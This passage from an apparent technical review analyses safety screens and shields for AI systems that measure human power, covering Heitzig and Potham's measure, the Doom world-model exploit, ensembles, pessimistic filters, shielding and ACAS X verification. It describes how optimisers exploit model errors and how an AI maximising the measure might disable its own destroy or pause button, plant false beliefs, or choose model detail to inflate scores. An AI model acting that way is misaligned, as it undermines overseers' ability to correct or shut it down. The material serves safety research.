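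The right-hand side is the value of a future in which human power stays at today's level forever. For one person with 1 bit of power, with γ<sub>r</sub> = 0.9 and the other parameters set to 1, each step at this level is worth −0.5, so the action has to lead to a future worth at least −5. If the person can choose between two roads out of a valley, and a landslide is about to close one of them for good, each step after the landslide is worth −1. The future is then worth −10 whatever the AI does, so no action is permissible, including doing nothing.

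The rule can also be too lenient. If a new bridge and a railway were about to raise the person's power from 1 bit to 2, an AI could stop both projects, keep the person at 1 bit, and still satisfy the rule. Comparing each action with what would happen if the AI did nothing would fix both cases. Doing nothing would always pass, and blocking the projects would count as a loss of power. This would bring back the problems with using inaction as a baseline, but they seem less serious than having no permitted actions.

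Another weakness is that a future that stops early looks better than one that continues, because every step adds a negative amount to the value. The axioms in effect treat the time after the model ends as though everyone had unlimited power. With the same parameters, an action that leads straight to a final state with no human power has an *L* of 0, while continuing indefinitely at 1 bit has an *L* of −2.32. The exact rule also compares a future of limited length with one that never ends, so in a model with ten steps left, an action could pass even if power dropped from 1 bit to 0.38. Modellers who notice the problem can avoid it by making every possible future equally long and shortening the comparison to match.

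### Why maximise softly?

Heitzig and Potham's preferred design has no separate task and no limit. The AI tries to increase *L*, but only softly, choosing each action *a* with a probability proportional to

2<sup>β<sub>r</sub>*Q*(*a*)</sup>,

where *Q*(*a*) is the long-term human power that the AI predicts after the action, in bits. If β<sub>r</sub> is 0, the AI acts at random. As β<sub>r</sub> grows, it picks the best-looking action more and more reliably.

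Heitzig and Potham hold back from full maximisation because an action can appear to increase human power without doing so. The world model may be wrong, and the measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, which a strong optimiser might sacrifice. The guarantee that a full maximiser would not disempower humanity holds only relative to the world model and this definition of power. Heitzig put "guaranteed" in quotation marks in the abstract of a talk on the 2025 version.

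Soft maximisation gives less protection against larger modelling errors. The 2025 experiment used β<sub>r</sub> = 5, which makes an action that looks 1 bit better 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, times as likely. If an error makes a harmful action look 2 bits better than the best safe one, the AI chooses the harmful action 1,024 times as often as the safe one. With β<sub>r</sub> = 1, the ratio would be 4, but a low β<sub>r</sub> also makes the AI more likely to take actions that it correctly predicts to be harmful. Even at 5, if a hundred actions each look 1 bit worse than a single good one, the AI takes one of the hundred about three times out of four. A screen would remove all hundred. Soft maximisation also can't restore a distinction that the model lacks, so at the drinks machine, an AI using the coarse model would be as likely to toss a coin for the person as to let them choose.

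### Wishful thinking and the level of detail

In the conclusion of the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to attack the whole approach. Their warning about "wishful thinking" now covers the model's level of detail and its list of goals, as well as its training. They don't explain how the level of detail could lead to wishful thinking, but the formula for individual power shows one way.

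Measured power rises when a model merges outcomes that people can't control, as it did after the coin toss. It also rises when a model splits outcomes that people can control, provided the new states count as goals. Suppose chance assigns a person one of eight jobs, and they can set a lamp to any of 16 levels. A model with a single state for having a job and 16 states for the lamp would hide their lack of choice over jobs and count every lamp level toward their power. Both choices could look reasonable. An AI that chose its own level of detail and scored better when measured human power was higher would have a reason to describe the world this way, as would developers who want their system to pass a test.

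An error in the model of human behaviour can inflate measured power too. In the menu example, suppose the AI takes β to be 5 when it is really 3, so it overestimates how well people find the right option. It will offer 147 options and calculate that people have 5.22 bits of power. They actually have 1.10 bits, less than half of what they would have had with 19 options.

This suggests that people, not the AI, should choose the level of detail, and that they should do so before anyone knows how it will affect the result. It would also help to test the same action in several models with different cells. If one model predicts a loss and another doesn't, someone should investigate the difference before the AI acts. This check can still miss a loss if all the models leave out the same thing, because they would agree with one another.

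### Structure without meaning

Heitzig and Potham say that their measure relies mostly on structure, meaning the states, the available actions and the probabilities of moving between states, so an AI wouldn't need a deep understanding of what those states mean to people. They see this as an advantage over methods that need a theory of human values or a list of fundamental human capabilities, which is hard to draw up. The exception is that the behaviour model has to include people's habits, social norms and expectations of one another.

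The claim is true of the calculation but not of its inputs. The formulas treat all states and goals alike once someone has supplied them. But whether to count tea and coffee as different outcomes, and two patterns of foam as the same outcome, depends on what matters to people. If nobody decides this deliberately, the process used to build the states determines it by default.

One of the axioms requires power to depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. As a result, losing an important goal may barely reduce measured power. Suppose a list has 50 goals about consumer products and one about voting, and a person can attain all of them. Losing the vote reduces their power from log₂ 51 to log₂ 50, or by about 0.03 bits, while losing 25 of the products reduces it by almost one bit. A screen with a tolerance of 0.5 bits would therefore reject an action that took away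 the 25 products but allow one that took away the vote.

Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list of goals from how language models represent human goals, which would avoid collecting data about individuals. The list would then contain a good deal of meaning learned from what people have written. The approach would probably work well for common goals and less well for goals that few people write about, such as finding a meeting room with step-free access.

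Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that an AI which maximises this kind of measure can game the choice of goals, and they announce a separate paper on the problem and a possible repair. Heitzig is one of the paper's three authors, and there seems to be little independent criticism of the measure so far. The paper does not claim that the measure, or either of the two it is compared with, is a safe objective on its own.

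### What researchers have tested

The evidence comes mostly from toy situations that Heitzig and Potham solved mathematically. In one, a person who makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time tells an AI to do A or B, and the AI decides how often to ask for confirmation. Without confirmation, the person's capability for the goal they want is 0.89. Asking once raises it to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay. The 2025 version recommended asking twice. The recommendation changed because the 2026 formula also discounts the time taken by the final, successful round of questions. A model that leaves out short delays could therefore easily produce the wrong recommendation.

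The 2025 version also includes one learning experiment, in a small grid world where a locked door separates a person from part of the grid. The AI didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The learning method kept a separate table entry for every state, so the experiment did not test coarse models. In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham announced a further paper on estimating the measure in worlds too large to calculate it exactly, but it does not seem to have appeared yet.

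Some of the predicted behaviour would worry people who want to screen out actions that reduce human power. An AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this made their goals easier to attain. It might also interfere with its own off switch. In one toy situation, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. It disables the destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to use it, because destruction would end its help permanently. It leaves the pause button working only if the person's chance of pressing it at each step is below about 1 in 11.

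That threshold depends on how helpful the AI thinks it is. A working pause button adds 1 bit of choice, which the AI weighs against the help it expects people to lose while it is paused. If the AI estimated its help at 50 bits when the true figure was 10, Heitzig and Potham's approximation implies that it would disable the button once that chance exceeded about 2 per cent. A screen based on the same calculation would allow this, because measured human power would be higher with the button disabled.

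## A game-playing agent that exploited its learned model

An optimising system can find actions that succeed only because its model is wrong. For example, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a neural network's imitation of the game Doom, then ran it in the real game. In some settings, the agent survived almost to the time limit in the imitation but did no better than random play in the real game.

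### Learning to play inside a model

In this part of Doom, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the agent. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the agent averages more than 750 over 100 games.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. From these recordings, a compressor network learned to reduce each image to 64 numbers and then redraw it. A predictor network then learned to forecast the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. Its inputs were the current numbers, the agent's action and a memory of earlier steps. Together, these two networks formed the world model. The agent had only 1,088 adjustable weights. An evolutionary search tried many sets of weights and favoured those that kept the agent alive longest in the predicted game.

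The 64-number code acts as the abstraction, because the predictor can't distinguish images with the same code. The code omits quite a lot of detail. For example, the images redrawn from it don't always show the right number of monsters.

The predictor gives probabilities for several possible futures, such as one in which a monster fires and one in which it doesn't, and the simulation picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature, the simulation nearly always follows the most likely future. At a high temperature, fireballs move less predictably and the agent sometimes dies from bad luck. The table gives average scores and how much they varied.

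| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Leader of a public ranking | – | 820 ± 58 |

The agent trained at a temperature of 1.15 scored less than half as much in the model as those trained at the lowest temperatures, but more than five times as much in the real game. At 1.30, the model became too difficult to learn from, and the real score fell.

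### The fireball trick

In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could move to make it vanish. Neither trick works in Doom itself. The predictor had learned only from random play, so its predictions were unreliable for unusual sequences of moves, and the search found sequences where the errors favoured the agent.

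The agent also received the predictor's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This access made it easier for the agent to find moves that manipulated the simulation. A screen could have the same weakness if the planner can see its internal state.

At the lowest temperature, 0.1, the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, because the simulation never switches to the less likely future in which a fireball forms. Almost any behaviour gets a perfect score, so the agent learns nothing about dodging. A similar error in a screen would be easy to detect, because the model would predict no loss of power for actions already known to be harmful. The fireball trick is harder to detect, because ordinary test actions may never trigger it.

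Extra randomness probably helps because a trick that needs an exact sequence of predicted events fails when the events vary. But it can't make up for a variable the model leaves out, such as whether an off switch is connected. Ha and Schmidhuber also found the best temperature by running the agents in the real game, which would not be a safe way to tune a power screen.

### How a rare miss becomes the likely choice

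In the Doom experiment, the agent's score came directly from the faulty model. A screen only filters actions, so its errors matter most when the harmful actions it misses also score well on the task. The invented figures below show how quickly this can become a problem.

Suppose a system considers 1,000 actions, 100 of which are harmful. The screen passes all 900 harmless actions and misses 1 per cent of the harmful ones, so one harmful action passes. Task scores for harmless actions are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If scores for harmful actions are spread the same way, the highest-scoring action that passes has a 1 in 901 chance of being harmful, or about 0.1 per cent.

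Now suppose that taking control tends to score slightly higher, so that scores for harmful actions are spread evenly from 0 to 110. The missed action then has a 10/110 chance of scoring above 100, which no harmless action can do. The chance that the highest-scoring surviving action is harmful rises to about 9 per cent.

A wider search makes this worse, even though the screen still misses 1 per cent of harmful actions. With 10,000 actions in the same proportions, ten harmful actions pass, and the chance that at least one scores above 100 is 1 − (10/11)<sup>10</sup>, or about 61 per cent. With 100,000 actions, that chance is above 99.9 per cent.

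So far the misses have been random. If the screen instead misses the most profitable harmful actions, the results are much worse, even with only 1,000 actions and one miss:

| Harmful action that passes | Chance of choosing it if harm pays no better | Chance of choosing it if harm pays up to 10% more |
|---|---|---|
| A random one | 0.1% | 9% |
| The most profitable one | 10% | Above 99.9% |

A screen can fail in this way when the detail it leaves out also makes an action profitable. In the office example, if the manager likes the step-free room best, the screen passes a harmful swap that is also the one that pleases the manager most.

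The planner needs some way to discover this. If it uses the same coarse model as the screen, the rooms look identical and it has no reason to prefer that swap. But it might have a more detailed model, or learn from the manager's reactions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hardware experiment in which an evolutionary search had to design a circuit that produced a steady wave, without the capacitors normally used to keep time. One high-scoring circuit was a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. The search found it without any model of radio waves, by trying circuits in the real laboratory and keeping those with high scores.

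### How far ahead it is safe to plan

A more accurate model reduces the problem but rarely removes it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks two ways of behaving in the opposite order from reality. It proves that, on large sets of possible behaviours, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all behaviours correctly or rates them all equally good. The result still holds if the system considers only behaviours close to the best.

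Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also works out how far ahead a system can plan without risking a reversal larger than ε. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

*H* = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

Here δ is the model's largest error in predicting the next state, on a scale from 0 to 1. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold extends the horizon to only 101 steps.

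δ measures the model's worst-case error, not its average error. The merged off-switch model is wrong by 0.99 when the switch is disconnected, so δ is 0.99 and the safe horizon is only about two steps, however accurate the rest of the model is.

Planning over a short horizon seems to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on one simulated control task, and suggests this is probably because the system plans a short way ahead and replans at every step. A screen can't rely on a short horizon as much as a controller can, because a short forecast would miss slow losses of power.

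### Choosing less greedily

A system can also limit optimisation by not always choosing the best action, as in Heitzig and Potham's soft maximisation. Suppose the system in the example with 10,000 actions chooses at random from the top tenth of those that pass the screen. Its average score is about 95, compared with almost 100 for the best harmless action, and the chance of choosing a harmful action falls from 61 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Even if the screen misses the ten most profitable harmful actions, the chance is 1.1 per cent.

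This helps a screen whatever detail its model leaves out, because it doesn't depend on recognising the error. But over a hundred such decisions, the chance of at least one harmful choice rises to about 18 per cent if the screen misses actions at random, and 67 per cent if it misses the most profitable ones. That is too high if a single loss could be permanent.

### When models disagree

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task. Their predictions tend to be similar where they have plenty of data and to differ where they have little, so a system can treat differing predictions as a warning. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. Without a filter,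 the arm failed in 41 per cent of trials. A filter based on a single world model reduced this to 30 per cent. Adding an ensemble reduced it to 20 per cent, but the share of actions that the filter overrode rose from about 7 to 38 per cent.

An ensemble might have caught the fireball trick, which relied on unusual moves. An ensemble is most useful in a screen when an optimiser proposes something unlike anything in the training data.

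An ensemble can't reveal a detail that all its models discard. The predictors in Seo and colleagues' ensemble all use the same compressed code, so none of them can recover what the compressor dropped. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) makes the related point that an error in the compression stage carries through to later stages.

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general version of this limit for groups of AI judges. If an answer were worse and every judge overrated it by that much more, the scores and the disagreement between them would stay the same. Nobody can therefore work out the shared error from the scores alone. Similarly, five models that all leave out whether the off switch is connected could agree perfectly even if pressing it did nothing.

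Adding more models doesn't solve this. If the judges' errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging *J* judges multiplies the variance of the error by

1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*.

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 60 per cent of a single judge's, and adding more judges cannot reduce it below 50 per cent.

Shared errors are a particular concern for a power screen because it has to predict how people will behave. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied groups of AI models that simulate people's answers. Among the estimated differences that its test could settle, 63.7 per cent were invalid. Discarding the 20 per cent of estimates on which the models disagreed most lowered the invalid share only to 54.8 per cent.

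Checking predictions against what happens can expose a shared error only if the error affects something people observe. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes correcting a safety estimate during use, based on the model's recent prediction errors. This correction would not account for a disconnected off switch until someone pressed it, because the switch would cause no prediction errors before then.

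### Pessimism and its cost

A pessimistic system avoids actions whose results it can't predict confidently, or sets a stricter threshold to account for its model's mistakes. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested stricter thresholds on a robot that tilted an opaque bottle. The bottle was either empty or full of rice, and the robot had to avoid spilling any. One model used only a camera, and the other also had a touch sensor. They used 50 recorded spills to set each model's threshold so that it should allow only about 12 per cent of spills.

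With a full bottle, both systems spilled rice in 14 per cent of trials. With an empty one, the system with touch allowed the harmless pouring in 60 per cent of trials, while the camera-only system allowed it in 18 per cent. Pessimism therefore made up for the missing touch data but caused many more false alarms. It also required examples of the failure, which designers may not have for a new way for people to lose power.

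Repairing the model can avoid some of this drawback. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people which of two predicted sequences looks more realistic. In tests with a simulated judge, 1,600 comparisons raised the accuracy of predictions in small mazes from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent. People can easily spot an agent walking through a wall, but they are less likely to notice a missing legal right. The method also chooses what to ask about by looking for disagreement within an ensemble of models, so it may never ask about a right that all the models leave out.

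Designers can also make the model keep a detail they know matters. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it overheated. With a camera-only model, the robot failed in 85 per cent of trials. When they trained the model to predict infrared images as well, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, still with only the ordinary camera during the test.

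*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows that good average results can hide the fact that a model has discarded a detail. A simulated ball had to avoid the walls of a maze and a block whose position varied. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's compressed code dropped it. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the safety filter never distinguished the dangerous scene from the safe one.

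The filter's threshold was set to miss about 2 per cent of hazards. It missed 1.8 per cent overall, but 15.3 per cent of those caused by the block. A filter using a separate compressor, trained only to predict safety, missed 2.9 per cent of the hazards caused by the block and refused about half as many safe actions.

The 2 per cent limit applies to random actions like those in the recorded data. Mootz and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to extend it to actions chosen by a planner. If the shortest route ran past the block, a planner would probably propose more of the dangerous actions that this filter tends to miss.

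## Worst-case shields computed on merged states

A filter tuned on recorded data can miss the dangerous actions that a planner is most likely to propose. Shielding avoids this by blocking actions based on what could happen next, rather than how often they have led to harm in the past. A shield removes every action after which the system could no longer be guaranteed to keep a given safety rule. Shielding is the most developed method for blocking actions with a simplified model, and researchers have proved guarantees for it that depend on how the model merges states.

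### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard construction and illustrates it with a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the inlet valve is open. A learning agent controls the valve and tries to save energy. To limit wear, it must wait at least three seconds between opening and closing the valve, in either order.

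The construction has four steps.

1. Write the rule as an automaton, a simple machine that reads events one at a time and enters an error state if they break the rule. For the tank, its state shows how recently the valve moved.
2. Describe the environment with a second automaton, which is the abstraction. It contains the possible changes in water level but not their probabilities, and it must allow everything that can really happen.
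3. Combine the two into a game between the system, which picks actions, and the environment, which picks what happens next. The system loses if the rule's automaton ever enters its error state. The winning region contains the states from which the system can avoid this forever, whatever the environment does.
4. In each state, remove every action that could lead out of the winning region.

To find the winning region, a computer starts with all the states that don't break the rule. It deletes any state where every available action might lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until no more states can be deleted.

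The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. Starting from 93 litres, the tank would reach 99 at most, but from 94 it could fill up. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres once the valve closes. It therefore acts several seconds before the tank could fill up or run dry. A power screen must also act early, because the action that makes a loss unavoidable may come long before the loss.

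Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far. Any false alarms therefore come from the abstraction.

The abstraction can be very coarse. In another test, an agent learned to drive a simulated car around a block, and the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

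But the guarantee covers only environments that fit the abstraction. If the inflow surged to 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could flood the tank. The construction counts any such surprise as a win for the system, because the system is only required to handle environments that fit the abstraction. Every action after that also counts as winning, so the shield stops blocking anything. A power screen should instead fall back on a cautious default when something happens that its model had ruled out.

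### One cell with two states

The tank's shield can ignore probabilities because its rule must never be broken. Other shields allow a small probability of harm, and their predictions depend on how they treat merged states. Suppose a cell contains two states, and the same action ends human control with probability 0.01 in the first and 0.30 in the second. The shield blocks actions with a risk above 0.05. If 95 per cent of past visits to the cell were to the first state, the average risk is

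0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0245.

| How the model treats the two states | Predicted risk | In the first state | In the second state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell, average | 0.0245 | Pass | Pass |
| One cell, worst case | 0.30 | Block | Block |
| Two cells | 0.01 and 0.30 | Pass | Block |

Averaging allows an action whose risk is six times the limit. The average also depends on which states the agent visits, and the agent can change that. Suppose the agent can tell the two states apart but the shield can't, and the second state gives more reward. An agent trained for reward will learn to go there first. If it then takes the action ten times, the model predicts a 22 per cent chance that people lose control, but the true figure is 97 per cent.

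Updating the average doesn't help much. If it was computed from 1,000 visits, the agent would have to visit the second state another 102 times before the estimate rose above 0.05. At a risk of 0.30 per visit, people would lose control by about the third or fourth visit on average.

An agent can also lower an average that is too high. If 200 of the 1,000 visits had been to the second state, the average would be 0.068 and the shield would block the action. After another 450 visits to the first state, the average would fall to 0.05 and the action would pass in both states. An agent can do any of this without intending to if training rewards the behaviour that leads to it.

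With a worst-case abstraction, the agent can't change the risk estimate of 0.30 by visiting some states more often than others. But if it keeps visiting each state as often as before, 95 per cent of the blocked actions will have a risk of only 0.01.

### Probabilities known only as ranges

A designer rarely knows the exact risk even in a single state. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each exact probability with a set of possible ones, usually a range estimated from samples. An imaginary adversary then chooses from each set, and the shield has to keep the probability of breaking the rule below a limit, *p*, whatever the adversary chooses.

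It does this with a violation budget, which limits the agent's probability of breaking the rule from its current state onward. The budget starts at *p*. At each step the agent assigns a new budget to each state that might come next, and the worst-case average of these budgets must not exceed the current one. Each state's budget must be at least the risk of breaking the rule from there under the safest behaviour.

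Suppose the budget is 0.05, and an action leads to a dangerous state with a probability between 0.02 and 0.1. From that state, even the safest behaviour breaks the rule with probability 0.3. Otherwise the action leads to an ordinary state from which the agent can avoid all risk. The adversary picks 0.1, so the action uses 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 of the budget. The remaining 0.02 gives the agent a budget of 0.02/0.9, or about 0.022, in the ordinary state, which it reaches with probability 0.9. If the risk from the dangerous state were 0.6, the action would use 0.06 and exceed the budget, so the shield would allow it only as part of a random choice with a safer action. If the safer action carried no risk, the agent could take the dangerous one with probability up to 5/6.

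The budget covers the whole run, so it also catches a long series of small risks that would each pass a separate check.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is sound and approximately optimal. "Sound" means that every way of behaving that the shield allows keeps the rule with probability at least 1 − *p*, whatever the adversary does. "Approximately optimal" means that for every safe way of behaving, the shield allows one that earns at least as much reward, minus a small error. The error disappears if the shield uses exact worst-case risks instead of upper bounds on them.

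The detailed system can have infinitely many states, as long as the abstraction has finitely many cells. Soundness requires all the states in a cell to have the same safety-relevant labels, the same available actions and the same sets of probabilities for moving to each cell. This is the earlier condition for harmless merging, applied to sets of probabilities.

Optimality also requires each sequence of cells and actions to be compatible with only one sequence of detailed states. Otherwise the best safe behaviour might depend on differences the shield can't detect, in which case the shield couldn't certify it.

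The cell in the example above doesn't meet the soundness condition, because its two states have different risks. A designer can fix this by assigning both states the range from 0.01 to 0.30. The true probabilities lie within this range, so the guarantee covers them. The shield then treats the cell as having a risk of 0.30.

Sampling the merged cell would not produce this range. With 20,000 samples taken in the old proportions, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk would run from about 0.022 to 0.027. More data would narrow the interval, but it would still exclude both true values. Because the interval measures uncertainty about the average rather than the difference between the hidden states, a shield that relied on it would pass the dangerous action despite looking rigorous.

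### What the robust shield did in tests

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on three simulated tasks, with two versions of each. One task was a Pacman game on a small map, where the agent collects coins while avoiding a ghost. The map's 28 free squares allow up to 2<sup>28</sup>, or about 268 million, arrangements of coins for each position of Pacman and the ghost. The shield ignores the coins and uses only the positions and directions of the two characters, which leaves 4,624 states. In a video-streaming task, the shield ignores how full the data buffer is, which reduces the number of states from 44,440 to 2,222.

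Both abstractions discard something that affects the reward but not the risk. In Pacman, the past route determines which coins are left, so the extra condition holds and the optimality result applies. Only the soundness result applies to the streaming example, because the buffer empties at random and many different buffer histories fit the same sequence of cells.

The shields used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, with an overall confidence of 95 per cent. In the standard Pacman game, the safety limit was that the ghost could catch the agent in at most 5 per cent of games. The robust shields met the required safety level in every task, and as the number of samples grew, the agent's reward approached what it earned with a shield that used the true probabilities. With a shield that used a single best estimate for each probability, the agent often earned more but frequently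 broke the safety limit when samples were few. Each safety score came from only 15 test games, averaged over three random seeds, so the proofs are stronger evidence than the experiments.

With too few samples, the ranges in one version of Pacman were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Even thousands of samples can't show that an event missing from the data is impossible, so the designer has to know which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for any that do. For human power, the minimum-probability assumption would be that every possible way of losing control has at least some stated probability.

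### Learning the cells and splitting them

If nobody has a model of the environment, a shield may be able to learn one. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano et al., 2022) builds the abstraction while the agent trains. The method merges two situations once a long enough sequence of events has had the same results in both, so that a crash in one place can be evidence of danger in similar places. Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe if the learned model correctly abstracts the real system, which it does once the data include a certain set of informative sequences.

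The shield can prevent the agent from collecting these data by blocking some of the actions that would produce them. Waga and colleagues answer that the shield becomes safe in the long run if the agent explores the allowed actions enough. Until then, the shield treats actions the agent has never tried as safe, because blocking them all would stop the agent from learning.

The learned shield reduced the number of training runs with unwanted behaviour in all seven simulated tasks. The reduction was about 77 per cent in a car-racing game but only about 20 per cent in a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot. In that grid world, the controller trained with the shield avoided unwanted behaviour in 73 per cent of test runs, compared with 80 per cent for one trained without it, probably because the shield had blocked some useful practice.

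*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) describes a more selective way to merge states. The method encloses known unsafe states in boxes and merges neighbouring regions that behave alike, so large safe areas become a few cells while the cells near known dangers stay small. It reduced 3,200 states to 30 in one grid world, but only 64 to 50 in a game about crossing a frozen lake with scattered holes.

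Their method uses the coarse model to find short routes to danger, and the agent practises avoiding them in simulation. It isn't a shield, since it never blocks an action. In the grid world with 3,200 states, the safety rate during training rose from 0.30 to 0.57.

When the agent finds an unsafe state inside a cell labelled safe, the method splits the cell. This refinement corrects a false negative. A known unsafe state never goes back into a safe cell, but the method presumes that unexplored states are safe, so the agent must reach a danger before the model can represent it. That is acceptable for a hole in a simulated lake but not for a permanent loss of control.

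A worst-case shield can use refinement in the opposite direction. It starts with large cells and blocks an action throughout a cell if the action might be dangerous in any of its states. The designers then look for false alarms and split the cells that cause them. In the two-state example, splitting the cell would allow the action in the first state and keep it blocked in the second. If the worst-case figures are correct, each split can only remove false alarms, so the shield starts out too cautious and becomes more useful. But a split helps only if the shield can observe the difference between the two states while it is running.

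### ACAS X and 649 billion grid points

Aviation engineers have faced a similar problem on a much larger scale. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace the collision-avoidance system that large passenger aircraft were required to carry. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X issues instructions to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. It chooses them using a table built from a simplified model of encounters between two aircraft.

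The designers divided distances, speeds and angles into a grid and used a Markov decision process to score every possible piece of advice at each grid point. Near collisions carry a large negative score and disturbing the pilot a small one. In flight, the system interpolates between the nearest grid points and gives the advice with the best score. This method optimises an expected value with a penalty for danger, so the resulting table of scores is not itself a shield.

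Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) compared this table with a worst-case model in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. A near collision here means two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For each piece of advice, they worked out a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice can't have a near collision. They used a computer proof checker to prove these regions correct for aircraft that move continuously, not from one grid point to the next. Then they checked the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 grid points.

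If pilots are assumed to take three seconds to react, then at 97.7 per cent of the points either the table's advice was provably safe or no provably safe advice was available. At the other 2.3 per cent, about 15.2 billion points, the table gave advice that was not provably safe although a provably safe alternative existed.

Some of these points revealed real faults. In one case, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet a minute towards another that was 1,200 feet above it and descending at the same rate. If both had carried on, they would have passed each other's altitude safely. The table's instruction to stop climbing led to a near collision about 20 seconds later. A major cause was a poor estimate of the horizontal timing, which the developers then worked to improve.

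Most of the 15.2 billion points were less serious. The first check assumed that the pilot would follow the same advice forever, although ACAS X can change it during the encounter. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, allowed for one later correction. This more realistic model removed at least 94 per cent of the points, leaving between 31.6 million and 898.7 million, depending on how quickly and strongly they assumed pilots would react. The check took about eight days on ten computers with 48 processor cores each.

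The ACAS X grid is finest where precision matters most. When the aircraft are within 400 feet of each other in altitude, the grid points are 50 feet apart. Beyond that the spacing widens, and the last step is 4,000 feet. Ji and Filieri's method also adds detail where it is needed, but it uses accidents to find those places, whereas the ACAS X designers chose the spacing from their knowledge of flight.

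Jeannin and colleagues call their 2016 comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification, because it doesn't cover the advice between grid points. Interpolation can make one piece of advice score best in the middle of a cell even if it isn't best at any corner. They propose flagging each cell that contains both a point where some advice is unsafe and a point where the system would give that advice. These might be different points, so some flags would be false alarms. They could then split the flagged cells and test the pieces.

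The safe regions also depend on the assumptions that both aircraft fly straight, that the system has their exact positions, and that the other aircraft doesn't react. The model therefore doesn't cover two aircraft that both respond to warnings. A power screen has a similar gap if it assumes that people won't change their behaviour when an AI acts.

The system also has to be verified again when it changes. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) notes that other researchers trained a neural network to approximate the table, which saves storage and computing time, but the network then needs its own verification. Proofs are becoming easier to redo. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shortens an ACAS X safety proof from more than 200 proof-checker instructions to 16.

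Jeannin and colleagues suggested several ways to use the safe regions. One was to check the table's final advice and replace it if it fell outside the safe region, which would turn the regions into a shield. Another was to give unsafe advice a prohibitive penalty when calculating the table, but this leaves open how large the penalty should be. They found the first option conceptually cleaner and noted its stronger theoretical guarantees, although it adds a component to the system.

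### From collisions to human power

Aircraft designers can state exactly what a near collision is, and seven variables describe an encounter well enough for the table. Designers of a power screen would first have to decide which states count as a loss of power, then find variables that distinguish them from safe states. The guarantee holds only if no cell labelled safe contains a power-losing state. In the office model, a cell labelled "enough free rooms" could still include a state with no step-free room. The proof of soundness doesn't rule out this mistake, because it assumes the labels are correct.

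Labels are enough to enforce a rule such as "the off switch must stay connected". A limit on losses relative to a baseline is harder to enforce because the shield has to compare two futures. Judging both by their worst state can hide the loss, as in the off-switch example, where both figures were 0.

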